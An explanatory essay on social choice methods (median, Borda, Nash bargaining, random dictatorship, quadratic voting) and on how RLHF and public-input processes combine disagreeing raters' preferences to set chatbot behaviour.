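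Suppose the landlord will close the courtyard if the tenants can't agree, and each tenant considers that as bad as being 10 hours from their peak. Compared with closure, x quiet hours would give three tenants a gain of 10 - x each and the two night workers a gain of x each. The product of the five gains, (10 - x)³x², is largest at 4 hours. But if closure would be as bad for the night workers as being 20 hours from their peak, the product is largest at 0 hours. The night workers get less because they have more to lose if the tenants can't agree, which makes sense as a prediction of how bargaining will end but is hard to defend as fair.

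**Random dictatorship** picks a voter at random and adopts that person's favourite. Voters gain nothing by lying, because a voter's report matters only if that voter is picked, and then it decides the outcome. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied which voting rules that use chance are strategy-proof. If people may hold any ranking without ties, random dictatorship is the only method that is both strategy-proof and efficient. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of it keeps both properties once people can be indifferent between options.

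The night workers would have a 40% chance of getting 10 hours, and over many decisions they would win about that often, compared with never under the median. But the rule never picks a compromise, and one eccentric among a thousand voters has a one in a thousand chance of deciding for everybody.

**Payments** can get people to report honestly how strongly they care. In Edward Clarke's 1971 scheme, each person states an option's dollar value to them, the option with the highest total wins, and anyone who changes the result pays for the loss this causes the others. Suppose three tenants value 0 hours at $10 each, and two night workers value 10 hours at $20 each. The night workers win by $40 to $30. If either of them were absent, the other side would have won by $30 to $20, so each pays $10. A tenant on the losing side would have to claim more than $20 to reverse the result, and would then owe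 $20 for something worth only $10 to them.

The scheme fails if people collude. If two of the three tenants who want 0 hours each claim $1,000, their side wins and neither pays anything, because it would still have won if either one were absent. The payments also have to leave the group, since returning them could affect what people report.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Quadratic Voting*, propose letting people buy votes at a total price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. Lalley and Weyl show that under standard conditions this gives efficient results in large populations. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, uses approximate calculations to estimate that collusion would usually do only limited harm. A rich person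 can still buy more votes than a poor person who cares equally. In a later paper also called *Quadratic voting*, Lalley and Weyl describe people paying with "voice credits" instead of money.

| Method | What people report | What it assumes | Does honesty pay? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Their peak | A shared axis and single-peaked preferences | Yes | A bare, mild majority can leave an intense minority with nothing |
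| Utilitarian sum | The utility of every option | Agreed weights and probabilities | Not without payments | Large losses for a few can be outweighed by small gains for many |
| Borda count | A full ranking | Places in a ranking reflect strength of preference | No | Adding similar options can change the winner |
| Worst-off first | Their well-being under every option | Levels of well-being are comparable | No | The number of people affected doesn't matter |
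| Nash bargaining | The utility of every option and of no agreement | Everyone knows what happens without an agreement | No | People with more to lose get less |
| Random dictatorship | Their favourite | People accept chance and have one favourite | Yes | An option that almost everyone dislikes can win |
| Payment-based methods | A money value, or the number of votes they want to buy | Money measures intensity, and people don't collude | Yes in Clarke's scheme, roughly in quadratic voting | Wealth counts, and groups may cheat |

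### Choosing between them

Whether the median is one of only a few workable methods depends on what a group requires. Suppose the rule must use neither chance nor money, treat everyone alike and give no one a reason to lie about their preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no such rule exists when three or more options can win, unless preferences are restricted. If preferences are single-peaked, Moulin's theorem shows that the only efficient rules based on reported peaks are the median and its phantom-voter variants. Dropping any one of these requirements makes other methods available.

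The median works best for choosing an amount, such as a budget or a speed limit, when people have reasons to exaggerate and no permitted amount would do anyone serious harm. If some amounts would cause such harm, the group can first rule them out to protect the worst-off, then take the median of people's choices among the rest.

A group that can measure what people need, instead of relying on what they claim, has less reason to avoid the mean or the utilitarian sum. For example, a hospital deciding where to station an ambulance knows where its patients live and can calculate their travel times. The median can't be used if the options have no natural order, but the Borda count may work for a panel of judges who trust one another and have a fixed list of options. Nash bargaining suits a few parties who can each walk away.

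The hardest case is a lasting minority that cares intensely about many ordinary decisions, none serious enough to need protection as a right. Under the median rule, the majority would win every time. Quadratic voting would let the minority win some of the decisions it cares about most, provided everyone gets an equal allowance of voice credits to spend across all the decisions. If that is too complicated, the group could pick someone at random to make some of the smaller decisions.

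## How training on human feedback combines disagreeing raters

Companies that train chatbots also have to combine conflicting preferences, because the people who judge a chatbot's answers often disagree about which is better. They usually train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that RLHF tends to act like the Borda count, even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

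### From comparisons to a single score

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write reasonable answers. Training then takes three steps:

1. Raters read a prompt and two possible answers, and pick the answer they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, called its reward. Answers that raters tend to pick should get higher rewards.
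3. The developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The second step usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have rewards r_A and r_B, then

chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B - r_A))

If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

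The formula ignores which rater made which choice. If 60% of raters pick A, it treats each rater as having a 60% chance of picking A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this assumes the raters share one judgment, which each reports with some error. If the raters actually want different things, fitting the reward model also decides how much each view counts.

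*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't reflect society's preferences.

### Five raters and three answers

Suppose three raters rank the answers A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A, as in the earlier Borda example. Their preferences are single-peaked on the axis A-B-C, and A is both the median peak and the Condorcet winner. Each rater compares every pair of answers once.

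| Comparison | Raters' choices | Share who pick the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 5 to 0 | 100% | 82% |

B wins 7 comparisons, A wins 6 and C wins 2. If we set A's reward at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for B and -1.24 for C. The reward model therefore puts B first and predicts that most raters would pick B over A, although most of them picked A.

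No three rewards can match all three results. A beats B and C by the same margin, which would require B and C to have equal rewards, but every rater prefers B to C. The best compromise raises B's reward and lowers C's, which puts B above A.

The third step can turn this small lead into a near-certainty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original chance of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives B about 1.4 times as often as A when β is 1, and 21 times as often when β is 10.

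In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues use the same pattern of preferences with three colours. They point out that A would have come first if the raters had compared only A and B, so RLHF, like the Borda count, violates Arrow's independence condition.

### Why rewards follow the Borda count

When the reward model fits as well as possible, each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. If the model predicted too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's reward slightly would improve the fit. In the table, A's predicted shares of 42% and 78% add up to 120%, as do its actual shares of 60% and 60%.

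An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance of beating any given answer, so it has more predicted wins. Since predicted and actual wins are equal, it also has more actual wins. Ranking answers by reward is therefore the same as ranking them by the number of comparisons they win, which is the Borda count if raters compare every pair equally often.

The proof assumes a very large number of comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives other answers. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, which can change the results in several ways.

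Some pairs come up more often than others. If the five raters compare A with B three times as often as the other pairs, A wins 12 comparisons and B wins 11, and the reward model ranks A first. Whoever selects the pairs therefore has some of an agenda setter's power, even if every rater answers honestly.

Near-identical answers can also distort the result, as they do in the Borda count. Adding a near-copy of C widens B's lead over A from 7-6 to 12-9. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. If C and its copy each count half, the totals go back to 7 and 6. The remedy depends on how the developer measures similarity. It also doesn't put A first, because C and its copy together still count as one answer.

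Developers sometimes reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems have used such labels. The fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority votes they win. A wins two votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. The Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, so a step that looks like data cleaning can determine whether the median answer wins.

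A real reward model also differs in scoring every answer to every prompt with the same parameters, so changing one answer's reward changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) observes that a model cannot reproduce the Borda count if its rewards must be a weighted sum of an answer's features. The Borda count never overrules a unanimous preference, but the paper reports that such a model can give the higher reward to an answer that every rater likes less. This happens when other comparisons influence the weights more than the unanimous one does.

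### Consulting a random rater

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) describe what pooled training does in another way. They assume that a person's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as how detailed or formal it is. Everyone sees the same features but weights them differently.

They then calculate how much of each feature a model's choices deliver on average, compared with choosing between answers at random. They call this list of amounts the model's impact. Because utility is a weighted sum of the features, a person's welfare depends only on the impact and their own weights. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they answer some queries differently.

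Their main result about RLHF is that a model trained on everybody's pooled labels has the same expected impact as drawing a rater at random for each query and following that rater's choice. This holds if the mix of queries in training matches the mix the model will face later.

We can check this with the five raters by treating A, B and C as separate features. A random rater would pick A over B 60% of the time, while the fitted model does so 42% of the time. But across all three pairs, both pick A in 40% of cases, B in 47% and C in 13%. Each rater is therefore equally well off on average whether the model or a random rater chooses, even though the model favours B over A and most raters prefer A. This match comes from the same equality between predicted and actual wins that produces the Borda count.

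The equivalence holds for a model that picks each answer with the probability the formula gives. A model trained until it always gives the higher-reward answer picks B over A every time. If a randomly drawn rater chose instead, the three who prefer A would still get their way 60% of the time.

If raters always pick the answer they prefer, pooled training is one of a family of rules called voting by issues. These rules treat each query as a separate issue, and an extra vote for an answer can never reduce its chance of winning. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare them with generalised medians, which extend the idea of phantom voters to several issues. Majority voting on every query is another such rule. With two options, placed at 0 and 1, the majority's choice is the median of the votes. Pooled training instead gives an answer with 60% of the votes a 60% chance of winning, as far as the reward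 model can match that share.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rule in the family is strategy-proof under their assumptions. Raters can say which answer they prefer but not how strongly, so they can't exaggerate. If the same group of raters labels every query, the rule is equivalent to random dictatorship. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each rater, because one model can match the rule's expected impact exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

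The protection disappears when raters are less consistent. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that someone with a mild preference might pick their preferred answer only 60% of the time. That person would do better to pick it every time, as if they felt strongly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating always helps the rater in this case, and that exaggerating more helps more. They don't consider manipulation a major problem for today's chatbots, but they expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

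They also applied several methods to real choices from four sources.

| Source | What people chose between | People and choices | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Chatbot answers | 2,387 people with at least 20 choices each | 15 |
| Moral Machine | Which group a self-driving car should save | People with 100 to 500 choices each | 20 |
| Kidney allocation | Which patient should get a kidney | About 400 choices each | 5 |
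| 412 Food Rescue | Which recipient should get donated food | 19 people with 45 choices each | 7 |

The researchers estimated the weights that best explained each person's choices, then calculated how well off that person would be under each method. Pooled training, random dictatorship and even the method that maximizes total welfare would each leave some people worse off on chatbot answers than if the model chose at random.

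Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone prevents this, because the method then gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Average welfare falls as the minimum rises, and most of that loss comes from accommodating a small number of people.

In theory, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total welfare when a few people care a great deal and almost everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. The four datasets didn't show that pattern, and random dictatorship lost only part of the best total in them. People disagreed about which features were good or bad in the chatbot and self-driving car data, but mostly about how much each feature mattered in the kidney and food data. When choices were highly consistent, random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than pooled training or maximizing the total.

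These are calculations from estimated preferences, so they don't show how people would react to chatbots trained in each way. They also depend heavily on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum. If length is a feature, a positive weight means longer is always better and a negative weight means shorter is always better, so neither fits someone whose favourite length is 200 words. Single-peaked preferences like this fit the model only if it includes another feature, such as the square of the length.

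### Averaging people's weights

A developer could also estimate how much weight each person gives to each feature of an outcome, then average those weights across people. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for self-driving cars, using data from the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people chose who should survive an unavoidable crash. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, choosing the option that scores highest under the average weights maximizes total welfare.

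Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. They represent each list of weights as an arrow of fixed length, so only its direction matters. The larger the angle between the two groups' arrows, the more often the groups disagree. They asked how many of the disputed cases go the minority's way.

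The table applies their formulas to a minority that makes up 30% of the population.

| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins if everyone is honest | Disputes it wins if both groups report strategically |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 26% | 0% |
| 150° | 13% | 0% |
| 160° | 9% | No stable outcome |

Even when raters report their preferences honestly, the minority wins less than 30% of disputes, and that share shrinks as the groups' preferences move further apart. The two groups' arrows partly cancel, and the remainder points mostly in the majority's direction.

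The minority might try to correct this by reporting an arrow further from the majority's than its true one. But whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal the majority's true weights. Feffer and colleagues looked for pure-strategy equilibria, which are pairs of reports where neither group would gain by changing its own. Wherever one exists, the majority wins every dispute. For a minority of 30%, none exists once the angle reaches about 155°, so at least one group can always gain by changing its report.

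The result comes from a deliberately simple model in which the groups know each other's size and what the average looks like. Raters working for an AI company usually don't know these things, so the figures for honest reports seem more relevant to current training. Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which would let the minority win 30% of disputes, and taking the median of each weight, which would let the majority win every dispute even if everyone reported honestly.

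### Majority cycles among answers

A reward model assigns scores, so it can't represent a majority cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, cycles are the only obstacle to matching every majority preference. But even without cycles, standard training may not find rewards that agree with every majority, as the example of the five raters shows.

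If three raters have the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, each answer wins three comparisons, so all three answers get the same reward, as they would if nobody had any preference. The model then predicts that raters will split evenly on every pair, although every pair has a two-thirds majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that chance differences in training would probably leave one answer with a slightly higher reward, and the language model would then favour it for no good reason.

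Liu and colleagues argue that cycles should be very common. They assume that at least three raters draw their rankings at random, either with every ranking equally likely or with better answers tending to come higher. As the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 100%, and the chance that any answer is a Condorcet winner falls towards zero. Since a language model can give an enormous number of answers to one prompt, cycles seem unavoidable.

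But the conclusion depends on how the rankings arise. Both versions of the model give every possible ranking some chance, including those that don't fit any shared axis. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of raters is odd, there are no cycles, no matter how many answers there are.

A cycle may also have no effect on which answer gets the highest reward. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. If raters compared every pair equally often, the fourth answer would win the most comparisons and get the highest reward.

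*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in real results from MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge in 57 subjects, and found them in 51 subjects. However, the voters were measures of performance, such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the options were language models. A subject counted if any three of six measures produced a cycle among any three models, which makes cycles easy to find. Accuracy and speed can also conflict more sharply than two people's opinions of an answer, so the result is weak evidence about how often raters' preferences form cycles.

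In ranked elections, however, cycles seem to be rare. Fewer than 1% of those that Todd and Volić examined had no Condorcet winner. But elections have few candidates and many voters, whereas a prompt has many possible answers and often only a few raters. Measuring how often cycles occur in feedback would require several people to compare the same set of answers.

Some newer methods don't give each answer a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains two language models, each to give answers that raters would prefer to the other's. With Condorcet's three raters, the trained model gives each answer a third of the time. With the five raters, it always gives A, because A is the Condorcet winner. As with the median, the two raters who prefer B never get their preferred answer. In controlled experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that this approach followed majority preferences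 more reliably than standard RLHF.

### When pooled training works well enough

The reward model ranks two answers the same way a majority vote would if the winner of that vote does at least as well as the loser against every other answer. The winner then has more wins in total, and so a higher reward. The five raters' preferences don't meet this condition because A beats B, but only 60% of the raters prefer A to C, while all of them prefer B to C.

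If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters accurately, the condition always holds, so there are no cycles and the answer with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner. That assumption is plausible when raters want the same thing and differ mainly because they make mistakes, for example when judging whether code works. Halpern and colleagues note that methods like RLHF have done well on tasks where raters largely agree. The assumption is much less plausible for questions about politics or religion, where groups of raters may rank the same answers very differently.

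Another defence of RLHF relies on how developers collect labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majority votes and selects Condorcet winners if a single rater judges each comparison. But one rater's label can't show what most raters would choose, which weakens this defence.

Suppose we label each pair by drawing one of the five raters at random. The labels put B ahead of both other answers 40% of the time, but put A, the Condorcet winner, ahead of both only 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle, even though the five raters' majority preferences don't.

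One can also argue that B is better because it is a compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. The comparisons can't settle this dispute, since an even split between two answers could mean that nobody cares or that two groups are bitterly opposed.

Collecting slightly more information from raters would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out how many people hold each type of preference, while one is not. A developer could also ask several raters to judge the same answers and record who chose what. The developer could then identify any prompts where the rewards rank the answers differently from the majority of raters, which would show where the training method, rather than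 the raters, was deciding between the answers.

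## Using a median to set an AI system's values

A developer doesn't have to infer what people want from comparisons of answers. It could ask them directly where a setting should be and adopt the median reply. Suppose the setting is how cautious a chatbot should be when someone asks about doses of a medicine:

1. Answer in full.
2. Answer in full and add a warning.
3. Give only the doses printed on the packet.
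4. Give no doses and suggest asking a pharmacist.
5. Refuse to discuss the medicine.

The developer first has to decide who votes, what to ask them, which options to offer, how to combine the replies and when to ask again. A bad choice in any of these can undermine one of the theorem's conditions or people's reasons for accepting its result.

### Who counts as a voter

Black's theorem takes the group of voters as given, and the median peak is the Condorcet winner for whichever group the developer picks, so the result is only as legitimate as that choice. Suppose 65% of adults under 40 and 25% of older adults want level 2, and the rest want level 3. If half of all adults are under 40, 45% of adults want level 2 and the median is 3. But if 70% of the developer's raters are under 40, 53% of the raters want level 2 and the median is 2.

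In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used sortition, the drawing of lots used to fill citizens' assemblies, to correct for unrepresentative raters. They took raters from PRISM, a public dataset that includes demographic details, and set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age to match American adults. Each group's share could differ from its target by up to a tenth of that target. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members. A lottery chose among the possible panels, with odds set to give the least likely rater the highest possible chance of selection.

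The Hard Panel method trains a model only on the choices of one such panel. The Soft Panel method uses everyone's choices but weights each rater by their chance of selection, so a rater with a 40% chance counts twice as much as one with a 20% chance. The Hard Panel training objective, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, is the same as the Soft Panel objective.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and judged them by 75 principles from a separate American panel. They combined the judgments in six ways. In all six, the Hard Panel ranked first and the Soft Panel did better than counting all the data equally. The differences were greater for larger models.

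The main experiments used a single panel, so its lead over the Soft Panel may be partly luck. The quotas also apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right number of young people and of religious people but no young religious people. The quotas described Americans, but the panel included raters from several countries.

Sortition changes whose choices count but not how training combines them. A developer who wanted a median could apply the Soft Panel weights to people's reported peaks and find the position with no more than half the total weight on either side.

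Even a fairly drawn sample can have a different median from the population. If 45% of people want level 2 and the rest want level 3, a simple random sample of 145 people has about a one in nine chance of having a majority for level 2. Quotas reduce this risk only if they cover attributes that predict people's answers.

A developer can also choose the voters dishonestly. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) sorts manipulations by whether they affect standing (who counts), measurement (how designers find out what people value) or aggregation (how they combine the answers). Designers could count only their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people the way politicians gerrymander districts. Once the system is running, outsiders could stop opponents from taking part, change their values through propaganda or, in extreme cases, kill them. If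 AI systems ever count as voters, someone could make thousands of copies of one that shares their views.

A strategy-proof rule doesn't stop people from changing the result by adding voters. In the budget committee with peaks at 10, 20, 40, 70 and 100, the member at 100 can't raise the median by exaggerating, but can raise it from 40 to 70 by bringing in two allies who also want 100.

Baum argues that society's values can't settle who counts, because the answer determines what society's values are. He concludes that designers should either use a separate ethical standard or stop trying to match AI systems to society's combined values. The second option doesn't avoid the problem, since someone still has to choose the ethical theory that replaces the vote. The best reply is probably that ordinary elections also depend on rules about who may vote, and that those rules are easier to defend when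 nobody knows whom they will favour. A developer could publish the electorate and the quotas before collecting any answers, and have an outside body draw the panel.

### What to ask

The question has to concern one issue, and people's preferences over the answers have to be single-peaked. The medicine question may qualify. Someone whose favourite is level 2 probably prefers level 3 to level 5. But another person might think that partial information is more dangerous than full information or none, and rank level 3 last. Collecting full rankings from a sample of people would be worthwhile before relying on the median. Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings are single-peaked on this axis, so if most people's rankings were among them, that would be good evidence for the assumption.

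A median works much less well for a whole set of principles. If people can accept or reject each of 75 principles, there are about 38 billion trillion possible sets, and no obvious way to line them up from left to right. People could vote on each principle separately, but as with the swimming pool and the library, the winning principles may not work together. One majority might want the chatbot to answer every medical question, while another wants it never to give advice that should come from a doctor.

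The wording of the question determines what the median measures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Even if most say yes, they might answer differently if asked what the chatbot ought to do, given the law and copyright holders' interests. Similarly, people might want a chatbot to be less cautious with them than with everyone else. If one setting will apply to all users, the developer should ask how cautious the chatbot should be with everyone.

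### Which options to offer

A developer that writes the options is an agenda setter. If the chatbot is at level 5 and the developer asks only whether to move to level 4, people who want level 2 will vote yes. The move passes, though most of the people who voted for it would rather have gone further.

AI companies have already asked the public how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a process at Anthropic that runs from choosing a target population to training a model on principles gathered from the public. OpenAI has sought opinions on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through pilot studies (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*) and a worldwide survey (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025).

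| Exercise | Who took part | What they contributed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | A panel meant to represent the United States | Principles for a model | Trained and evaluated a model |
| Model Spec pilot studies | About 1,000 people | Reviews of model behaviour and proposed rules | Used the studies to develop ways of gathering wider public input |
| Collective alignment | Over 1,000 people worldwide | Views on how models should behave | Compared the views with the Model Spec and made changes where they disagreed |

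Letting participants propose rules or principles weakens the company's control of the agenda, because a popular option is no longer left out just because the company didn't think of it. But the companies still decided what to do with the answers. A company that trains an experimental model doesn't have to use it in a product, and a company that revises its own document can choose which disagreements to act on.

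OpenAI found that people largely agreed with the Model Spec, but this doesn't show that the document matches the median. Suppose 60 people want level 2 and 40 want level 4, and everyone accepts anything within one level of their favourite. All 100 would accept level 3, but the 60 would vote to replace it with level 2, the median.

To find the median, the developer would have to show people the whole range of options, let them add more, and ask each person for their favourite. It would also have to promise in advance to adopt the result, since otherwise it could repeat the process until it got a result it liked.

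### How to combine the answers

For a single setting, the developer can ask people for their preferred value and take the ordinary median, which is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked. Raters' comparisons of answers are harder to use because raters never state a preferred value.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show how a rater can gain by lying when a developer adds up everyone's rewards. They assume each rater's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Suppose answer A scores 1/2 for detail and 1/2 for caution, while answer B scores 3/4 for detail and 0 for caution. One rater cares only about detail, with weights (1,0), and another only about caution, with weights (0,1).

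| Weights the first rater reports | Total for A | Total for B | Answer chosen | True reward for the first rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the truth | 1 | 3/4 | A | 1/2 |
| (1,-1), a lie | 1/2 | 3/4 | B | 3/4 |

The first rater gains by pretending to dislike caution. Like the inconsistent raters in the work of Wojtowicz and colleagues, this rater lies by making the choices that someone with different weights would make. In the worst case, a single lying rater can reduce the total reward to almost nothing by pretending to care intensely about a feature nobody cares about.

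Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's own comparisons. The maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE, is the set of weights that makes the rater's choices most likely.
2. Mark out a region around each estimate that very probably contains the rater's actual weights.
3. Take the median of the raters' weights for each feature. Each rater's weights could be anywhere in their region, so this step produces a set of possible medians.
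4. Score each way the model could behave by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, then pick the behaviour with the highest score. This keeps the model from relying on a weight that looks high only because there is little data.

Suppose a third rater has weights (0.5, 1). The three weights on caution are then 0, 1 and 1, so their median is 1. If the first rater reports -1 or even -100 instead of 0, the median stays at 1.

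The method's guarantee depends on the model being able to set the average amount of each feature independently, anywhere within that feature's range, so that the possible combinations form a box. Moulin's result has a counterpart for the same shape. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists separate medians on boxes among its extensions to several dimensions.

When the possible behaviours form a box, the best one has as much of each feature as possible if the feature's median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. If the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. For a rater who wants more caution, either the AI is already as cautious as possible or the median weight on caution is negative, and reporting a higher weight can't make that median positive. As with peaks, when the number of raters is even, the developer has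 to use one of the two middle weights, not their average.

In practice the developer has only estimates, and an error can change the sign of a weight close to zero. Lying may therefore help a little. With probability at least 1 - δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most

c × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here k is the number of raters, d the number of features and n the number of comparisons each rater makes. Quadrupling n halves the bound if κ stays the same. The value of κ is larger when the answers a rater sees give little information about some of the ways the model could behave. Raters can't change κ, because it depends on the answers the developer shows them, not on their choices. The constant c has no stated value, so the formula shows how quickly the possible gain shrinks but not how large it is.

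Kleine Buening and colleagues let raters gain slightly from lying because preventing this entirely can greatly reduce the total reward. They prove that, without extra assumptions, any fully strategy-proof method with k raters will in some cases achieve no more than about 1/k of the best possible total reward, or about 1% with 100 raters.

The proof turns an ordinary vote into a training problem by giving each answer its own feature. Each of the k raters values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof method that doesn't use chance and can pick any of three or more answers must always pick the favourite of one rater, the dictator. Suppose that answer is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then picks an answer with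 a total value of about 1, when the dictator's second choice would have given nearly k.

Using chance doesn't solve this. If k raters each have a different favourite answer but share a second choice they like almost as much, a random dictator rule, which uses the favourite of one randomly chosen rater, always picks an answer worth about 1 in total and never the shared second choice, which is worth nearly k.

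This result doesn't apply to the median because the box assumption excludes such cases. When each answer has its own feature, giving one answer more often means giving the others less often, so the features aren't independent. Like single-peakedness in Moulin's theorem, the box assumption limits the situations a rule has to handle.

The box assumption is strong, and it fits badly with the moderate peaks that Black had in mind. On a box, the method has no reason to choose a moderate amount of a feature unless that feature's median weight is zero. Representing the person who wants 200-word answers takes a second feature, the square of the length. The box assumption then requires a model to set length and squared length independently, which it can't do. For example, if answers can have up to 400 words and the average is 400, every answer has 400 words, so the average squared length is fixed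 too.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the total reward approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. Their argument holds only if the median weight approaches the mean, which happens when weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. If 60% of raters give caution a weight of -1 and 40% give it +2, the median is -1 and the mean is 0.2, however many raters there are. The method then makes the model as incautious as it can, though maximum caution would give a higher total reward, so the problem of the intense minority arises here too.

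The method also needs a lot of data. Part of the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. With ten times as many raters, each would need to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that part the same. For a single setting that people can describe in words, asking them for their peaks is simpler and needs far less data.

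### When to vote again

People's opinions and a model's abilities both change, so a developer can't rely on one vote forever. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI keeps revising the Model Spec as it learns from use and feedback, including from collective alignment.

Choosing the date of the next vote is a form of agenda control. After a widely reported poisoning, the median on the medicine question might move from 2 to 4, and a developer that wanted a more cautious chatbot could call a vote that week. A fixed schedule would prevent this, with an exception for emergencies declared by someone other than the developer.

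Repeating the vote can also give people a reason to lie. Suppose the developer drops any level that fewer than 10% of people choose from the next vote. Someone who wants level 2 now but expects to want level 1 later might report level 1 to keep it on the list. The median is strategy-proof over several votes only if the answers to one vote don't affect the options in the next or who can vote in it.

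The developer should also test the axis again. If the chatbot gains access to users' medical records, the medicine question also involves privacy, and a single axis may no longer capture people's preferences. People may also have grown used to the current setting, so the new median may partly reflect the old one.

### Following only what nearly everyone accepts

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) argue that AI systems should follow only the social preferences that people generally share. Because of results like Arrow's, they don't expect society to have a complete ranking of the options, so they use a partial one. If nearly everyone prefers A to both B and C but people disagree about B and C, the partial ranking puts A first and leaves B and C unranked against each other. A system should then choose A when it can.

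Human rights similarly protect a few things that people broadly agree on and leave the rest open. Sometimes people also agree that an AI system's operator should be free to decide. Korinek and Balwit leave the remaining conflicts to governance and expect larger groups to agree on less.

This is a good reason not to put every question to a vote. But a chatbot has to respond somehow to anyone who asks about a dose. If the public disagrees about levels 2, 3 and 4, leaving the matter open in practice keeps the level the developer chose. The median is one way to settle such a dispute through governance. When Black's conditions hold, no majority prefers any other option to the median peak, so the median can't conflict with a widely shared preference.

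That protection can fail when there are several issues, because combining the median position on each one may produce a package that everyone likes less than some other package. Korinek and Balwit's approach is safer in that case, even if it leaves more undecided.

### Negotiating norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making combined preferences the goal of an AI system at all. They regard preferences as imperfect evidence of people's values. For example, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system that follows the majority will cause harm. They also doubt that one system could work out and satisfy all of humanity's preferences, or that any developer would have an incentive to build it. They warn that trying would concentrate enormous power.

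They would instead have the people affected negotiate norms for each kind of AI system, suited to its role. A chatbot would follow standards for a good assistant, and a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. Copyright holders might get a veto over copying, and the people most exposed to a harm might have more say in what counts as harmful. If the parties can't agree, they could each use their own system wherever that does little harm to others. Where it would do more harm, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree to.

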